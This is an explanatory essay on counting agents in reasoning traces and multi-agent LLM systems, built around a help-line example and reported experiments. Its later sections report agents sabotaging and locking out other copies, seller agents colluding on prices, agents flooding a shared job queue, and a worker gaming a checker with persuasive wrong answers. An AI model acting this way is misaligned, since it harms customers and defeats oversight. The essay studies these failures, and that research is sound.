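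| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | No significant increase listed | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 also used more of these behaviours on harder problems. In a statistical model, conversational and emotional behaviour accounted for more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the same training may have made the models both more accurate and more conversational.

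Kim and colleagues also asked Gemini to identify the separate perspectives in each trace and fill in a personality questionnaire for each one. The perspectives in reasoning models varied more in agreeableness and emotional stability than those in ordinary models, but less in conscientiousness. Gemini identified seven perspectives in one trace, in which DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a single sentence. They included one that proposed new wording and one that objected when the wording added a new idea.

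To check the method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the real numbers, and it assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that Gemini can separate speakers when there are several, but not that a trace has several speakers, since a person revising a sentence alone also proposes words and then objects to them.

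### Steering and training experiments

Two experiments tested whether conversation improves reasoning. The first used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that researchers can try to interpret. Kim and colleagues chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it in a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target.

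Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening it instead lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, all four conversational behaviours became more frequent, and the model checked its results about six more times per puzzle.

Conversational features in general had a much smaller effect. Strengthening a random one improved accuracy by only 4.2 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational feature. Much of the larger gain may therefore be specific to the surprise feature. An expression of surprise can make a model check its work without introducing a second speaker.

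After adjustment for length, the stronger feature also activated about 316 more personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related features per trace. But these categories include 20,891 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, almost two thirds, and terms from programming or finance are enough to count as expertise. The wider range of active features could therefore reflect several personas or one persona that tries more ideas.

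In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on the same kind of puzzle. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and the right format 10%, and conversation earned no reward. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more frequent. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to find answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased.

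They also gave some models 500 worked solutions to start from, written either as a dialogue between personas or as a monologue. The dialogues and monologues covered the same problems and reached correct answers.

| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

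The Qwen models later reached similar accuracy, so for them the dialogues mainly made learning faster. Models first trained on puzzle dialogues also learned to recognise false political headlines faster than models without that initial training. However, in the published examples, the dialogue contains a failed attempt and a correction, while the monologue goes straight to the solution. Training on monologues with the same mistakes and corrections would show whether the number of speakers matters.

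### Several agents or one author

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Their results are compatible with a single policy that has learned to write useful dialogue, as a playwright might write an argument between two characters. Shifts of perspective became less frequent after step 160, which fits this reading well, since the model used them less once they were less useful.

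The criteria that separated the help line's internal agents do not separate these voices. The voices all use the same weights, and none has its own processing limit. Each can use everything the others have written, so none lacks information that another has. In the training experiment, a single reward for the final answer applied to the whole trace, so the voices had no separate goals, and the causal test would count them as one agent.

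Counting priors is not decisive either. A persona's name can change which words the model predicts next, as a selector would, but so can almost any other word in the trace. Some evidence suggests that personas exist in more than the text. Earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to personality traits, and researchers can use these directions to change how a model behaves. But such a direction could be a selector that changes the model's style. The evidence for an internal agent would be stronger if the persona also adapted to the consequences of its behavior.

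A training experiment could test whether two personas in the same trace act like separate agents by giving them different rewards, for example one for proposing short solutions and the other for finding errors. If later changing one reward altered only that persona's behaviour, the two would have begun to act like separate agents. If both personas changed together, it would be simpler to describe them as two characters written by one policy.

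## What this means for modelling AI systems

The parts of many AI products are easier to identify than the voices in a reasoning trace, because a developer wrote a separate prompt for each part. Whether each part also counts as a separate agent depends on the criterion used.

Suppose a company replaces its help line with such a system. It receives written enquiries of three equally common kinds (billing, faults and cancellations), and each kind has its own right answer. A *planner* reads the enquiry and writes one of three plans. A *router* reads the plan and picks one of three specialised prompts. A *worker*, a language model with that prompt, reads the plan and writes one of three answers. A *checker* compares the answer with the enquiry and accepts it or returns it to the worker. If the answer is returned, the worker starts again from the same prompt and plan, with no record of its first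 attempt, and its second answer goes out unchecked.

### The system as a chain of policies

Call the enquiry w, the plan z, the prompt x, the first answer a and the verdict v. Up to the verdict, the system is a product of four policies:

P(z,x,a,v|w) = P₁(z|w) P₂(x|z) P₃(a|z,x) P₄(v|w,a)

The enquiry w does not appear in P₂ or P₃, because the router and the worker see only what the planner wrote. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of language models in the same way. Its agents can all be one model with different role prompts. In its version of planning and executing, however, the second agent sees the original task as well as the plan.

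Customers see only the final answer b. If R(w,z,x) is the probability that the checker returns the first answer, then

P(b|w) = Σ_{z,x} P₁(z|w) P₂(x|z) P₃(b|z,x) [P₄(accept|w,b) + R(w,z,x)]

The first term in the brackets covers answers the checker accepts, and the second covers answers from the second attempt. The left-hand side also describes a single agent, so modelling the system as several agents has to be useful for something other than describing behaviour, such as predicting the effect of changing one part.

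### Four ways to count

In the first case, each of the six prompts has its own weights and token limit, and each of the four roles has its own training reward. The planner earns a point for a plan that a grader finds clear, the router for picking the prompt that a person would have picked, the workers for an answer that the checker accepts, and the checker for sending back a wrong answer.

Counting priors with separate limits gives six agents: the planner, the router, three workers and the checker. Counting information sets gives 24. The planner has three, one for each kind of enquiry, and the router has three, one for each plan. The workers have nine between them, one for each combination of plan and prompt, and the checker has nine, one for each combination of enquiry and answer. Counting payoffs gives four agents. The causal test, which identifies parts that adapt when the consequences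 of their actions change, also gives four, because it merges the three workers, who share a goal.

The next table shows what happens if the company changes one feature and leaves the rest separate.

| What counts as an agent | Everything separate | Shared weights | Shared memory | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prior with its own limit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| An information set | 24 | 24 | 201 | 24 |
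| A payoff | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A part that adapts on its own | 4 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 1 |

If the roles share weights, training the checker can also change the planner. The system would count as a single agent under the causal test if every reward affected every role, but it would still count as four if the model learned to keep its roles separate.

With shared memory, every call reads everything written so far. The router can distinguish nine situations, the worker 27 and the checker 81, and a worker making a second attempt can distinguish another 81. The agent form therefore has many more agents, but the player has perfect recall, which makes it easier for the agents to work well together.

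The first count stays at six throughout because the token limits stay separate. If all calls read everything and also shared one token limit, the six priors would be factors of a single joint choice, and one agent would be enough. If the company only writes prompts and never trains the system, the running system contains no agent under the causal test, but the system and the company that rewrites its prompts together count as one agent.

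### What a narrow message loses

The chain of policies implies that later steps cannot use anything the plan leaves out. Suppose the planner writes the same plan for billing enquiries and cancellations. A worker that always gives the billing answer is right for half of these customers. The checker notices every mistake, but the worker repeats it. A worker that chooses between the two answers at random is right ¾ of the time, because it gets a second chance whenever its first answer is wrong. A worker that remembers the rejected answer is always right by the second attempt. The checker's verdict therefore supplies the information missing from the plan, but only a worker with a memory can use it fully.

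*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the limit on serial steps to teams of language models. The message a team passes on cannot contain more information about the right answer than everything a single agent can read. So if the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads, its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

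The experiment tested the prediction with four language models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Every arrangement had the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. In the chain, a planner split the question into steps, several workers solved them in order, and a final call combined the results. In the debate, two agents answered the whole question and then criticised each other. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

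| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no arrangement had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens on, the single agent did best on average. The debate almost caught up at 10,000 tokens, but the chain did not. This fits the prediction, because both debaters read the whole question, while the chain depends on messages between steps.

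But lost messages explain only part of the gap. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the chain got right. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared somewhere in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. In the other 101 it never appeared, and Tran and Kiela found that the chain tended to explore too widely and drift from the question.

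Another experiment tested what happens when a model cannot make good use of its input. With 30% of the input tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent still did better than the chain, but at 70% the chain was clearly ahead. Dividing the work into steps may help a model filter out misleading material, though the single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added instead.

### Agents with the same goal

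Now suppose that all parts of the help line share one reward, ignoring the checker. Like the original help line, the system can get stuck in an arrangement that is only person-by-person optimal. This could happen, for example, if the planner always writes the same plan and the workers always give the billing answer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which summarises a taxonomy of multi-agent risks, uses the term *miscoordination* for a failure to cooperate despite shared goals.

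Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a direct test with Claude, the company's family of language models. Four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each copy also knew something the others did not. Groups of most models chose correctly in only 17–36% of 400 trials, while groups of the stronger Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single copy with all the facts was right almost every time. The model and the goal were the same in both conditions, so the failure must come from dividing the facts among copies that had to share them through discussion.

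Larger tasks show similar problems but are harder to interpret. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents with different roles in an online fantasy game. The best of four models completed 52.0% of the tasks, and the problems included lost messages, confusion about roles and shared plans that failed. No single character had all the abilities a task required, so the result does not show how much of the difficulty was due to coordination.

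Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents based on two older models proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, many of which conflicted, and the teams accepted few of them. Two newer models avoided conflict mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning the agents roles or putting one in charge made little difference.

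A team can do much better if its members can see the state of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under a researcher's direction. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. They were able to keep track once a platform recorded which statements still needed a proof.

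Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, repeated the proof without that platform or a researcher in charge. One lead agent and 999 helpers worked in separate virtual machines and used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the earlier work, and produced a proof a seventh as long. The comparison was not controlled, because the team used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas proved in the earlier work, but the result does show that a very large team can succeed when the task suits it. This task suited a large team because an agent can use a lemma another agent has proved by knowing only its statement, not the reasoning behind it.

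The counts also diverged widely in this real system, where the team had two roles, 1,000 separate working contexts and one goal. The agents needed separate computing resources too. When Martin and colleagues ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Agents that share weights can also fail by being too similar. In an early version of the fantasy game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a queue for computing jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They all sent requests very frequently to get ahead, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Treating the agents as one policy that acts many times describes this behaviour better than treating them as a population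 of independent agents. These results suggest that a checker on the help line may overlook the workers' most likely mistakes if it is based on the same model as they are.

### Agents with different goals

If each role has its own reward, a role can do well while the company does worse. Suppose a worker can answer plainly or persuasively. Plain answers are right 80% of the time, and the checker catches every mistake. Persuasive answers are right 70% of the time, and the checker catches none of the mistakes. After a second attempt at any rejected answers, 96% of customers are served correctly with plain answers, compared with 70% with persuasive ones. But the checker accepts 80% of plain first answers and all the persuasive ones, so a worker that earns a point for each acceptance will answer persuasively, while one that shared the company's payoff would answer plainly.

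Different instructions can have the same effect as different rewards, even when the agents share weights. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking the others out, or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had first taken control by force. The initial conflict fits the prediction, but different goals do not determine how it ends.

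Agents with separate payoffs may come into conflict, but they may also collude at their customers' expense. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each instructed to maximise its own profit, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no private channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday cases in which several people share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Separate agents differ in both their goals and their information, so this comparison does not show which difference matters more. The remedies suggest that both matter. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly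 helped with the shared budget. Preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed food orders than simply trying again.

These experiments gave agents different instructions or users but did not train them with different rewards. Training the roles of one system together could teach them to cooperate or to exploit each other more skilfully. The experiments do not show which to expect.

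### When one agent is enough

A comparison between one agent and several is fair only if both have similar resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In the first kind of team, the workers never communicated. In the second they worked under a coordinator, in the third they discussed the task as equals, and the fourth combined the second and third. Single agents and teams had the same tools and prompts, and single agents could take more steps to make up for working alone.

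| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team, relative change | Worst kind of team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

A sixth set, of command-line tasks, gave mixed results. Over all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%.

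The records of individual runs suggest why the tasks differ so much. In financial analysis, one worker could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings. A single agent making a wall in Minecraft looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one worker to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third was necessary.

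Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of a task set. This tendency has exceptions, such as the office tasks. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones seem better at working together.

A smaller comparison had similar results. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), Lin tested six existing multi-agent systems and a single agent on ten sets of tasks, using the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same tools. One system roughly matched the single agent. The other five scored 2.56 to 11.29 percentage points lower and cost more. Lin also reports a score of 66.72% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, for a workflow the system designed while running. The best fixed team outside the Claude family scored more than 20 points lower, but this was a separate study, so the result may be due more to the model than to the workflow.

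A formula that ignores how a team of agents works predicts success rates almost as well as one that includes it. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' data, a formula with only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in new cases. Adding measures of communication, overlap, error and efficiency, and their interactions, raised this to 37.3%. The added measures were more useful for choosing how to arrange the agents. The full formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of new cases, compared with 54% for a formula based on ability alone.

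There is little reason to model many commercial systems as several agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, draws on conversations with companies that use AI agents. Some of these companies have a router that passes a customer's query to a specialist agent. The router usually passes on the whole conversation, the two do not discuss it, and often only one agent is active at a time. If the model calls also share weights and a single measure of success, the single policy P(b|w) probably predicts the system's behaviour as well as any description of its parts, and an analyst can estimate that policy from enquiries and answers alone.

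Separate agents are more useful in a model when the parts have different costs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic recommends using its expensive model Fable 5 to plan and the cheaper Sonnet 5 to carry out the plan. On a web research test, this combination reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. Gottwald and Braun's model can represent such a difference with separate prices of information.

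The size of a team also affects how many tokens it uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in the software projects it tested, each agent used the fewest tokens on average in teams of about eight, while total token use kept rising as teams grew. These figures measure token use, so they do not show that eight agents write the best software.

### Testing the parts and the whole

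A system can fail even when each of its parts works well. Suppose one team of developers trains a planner that labels billing enquiries A and faults B, while another team trains a router that sends A to the fault prompt and B to the billing prompt. Each part passes every test with its original counterpart. When the two are combined, every billing enquiry goes to the fault prompt and every fault goes to the billing prompt.

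A test of the whole system would reveal the problem but not which part caused it, because reversing either the planner's labels or the router's would fix it. A written specification of what A and B are supposed to mean would show which part is wrong.

Even when one part is clearly making mistakes, the overall success rate does not show which part it is. If 81% of customers get the right answer, the planner may be right 81% of the time and everything else perfect, or the planner may be right 90% of the time and the worker right for 90% of good plans. To distinguish these cases, a tester can supply correct plans and run the rest of the system. Success rises to 100% in the first case and to 90% in the second. Li and colleagues also tested roles in isolation to find out which abilities each one needs. For longer tasks, Shu and colleagues developed a measure of how much of a team's effort contributed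 to the result, calculated by tracing which actions led to others. Such a trace can show where an error entered, but for the planner and the router with opposite labels it would lead to both.

A checker also solves only part of the problem. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated that teams without communication multiplied errors in their working records by 17.2, while teams with a coordinator that checked the work multiplied them by 4.4. But this difference did not help predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. Final failure rates also differed much less, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's rate.

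Some failures occur only in groups. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that conformity and behaviour resembling collusion were fairly common in groups of agents, even though nobody had asked for them, and that safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent them. For example, the sellers that fixed prices were each following an instruction to make a profit.

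Reid and colleagues conclude that oversight must cover the system as a whole. They point out that finding the cause of a failure may require reconstructing a chain of actions from what the system recorded, and that some failures have no single cause. They also recommend that an identifiable person or organisation be accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the safeguards around it.

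For this purpose, it makes more sense to divide the help line into parts that someone can change, such as a prompt or a model, than into 24 or 201 agents. If one company controls all the parts, it can answer for the whole system and fix a mismatch in whichever part is easier to change. If a supplier owns the router, the two companies need to agree in advance on what the labels mean and keep records of the plans that passed between them.
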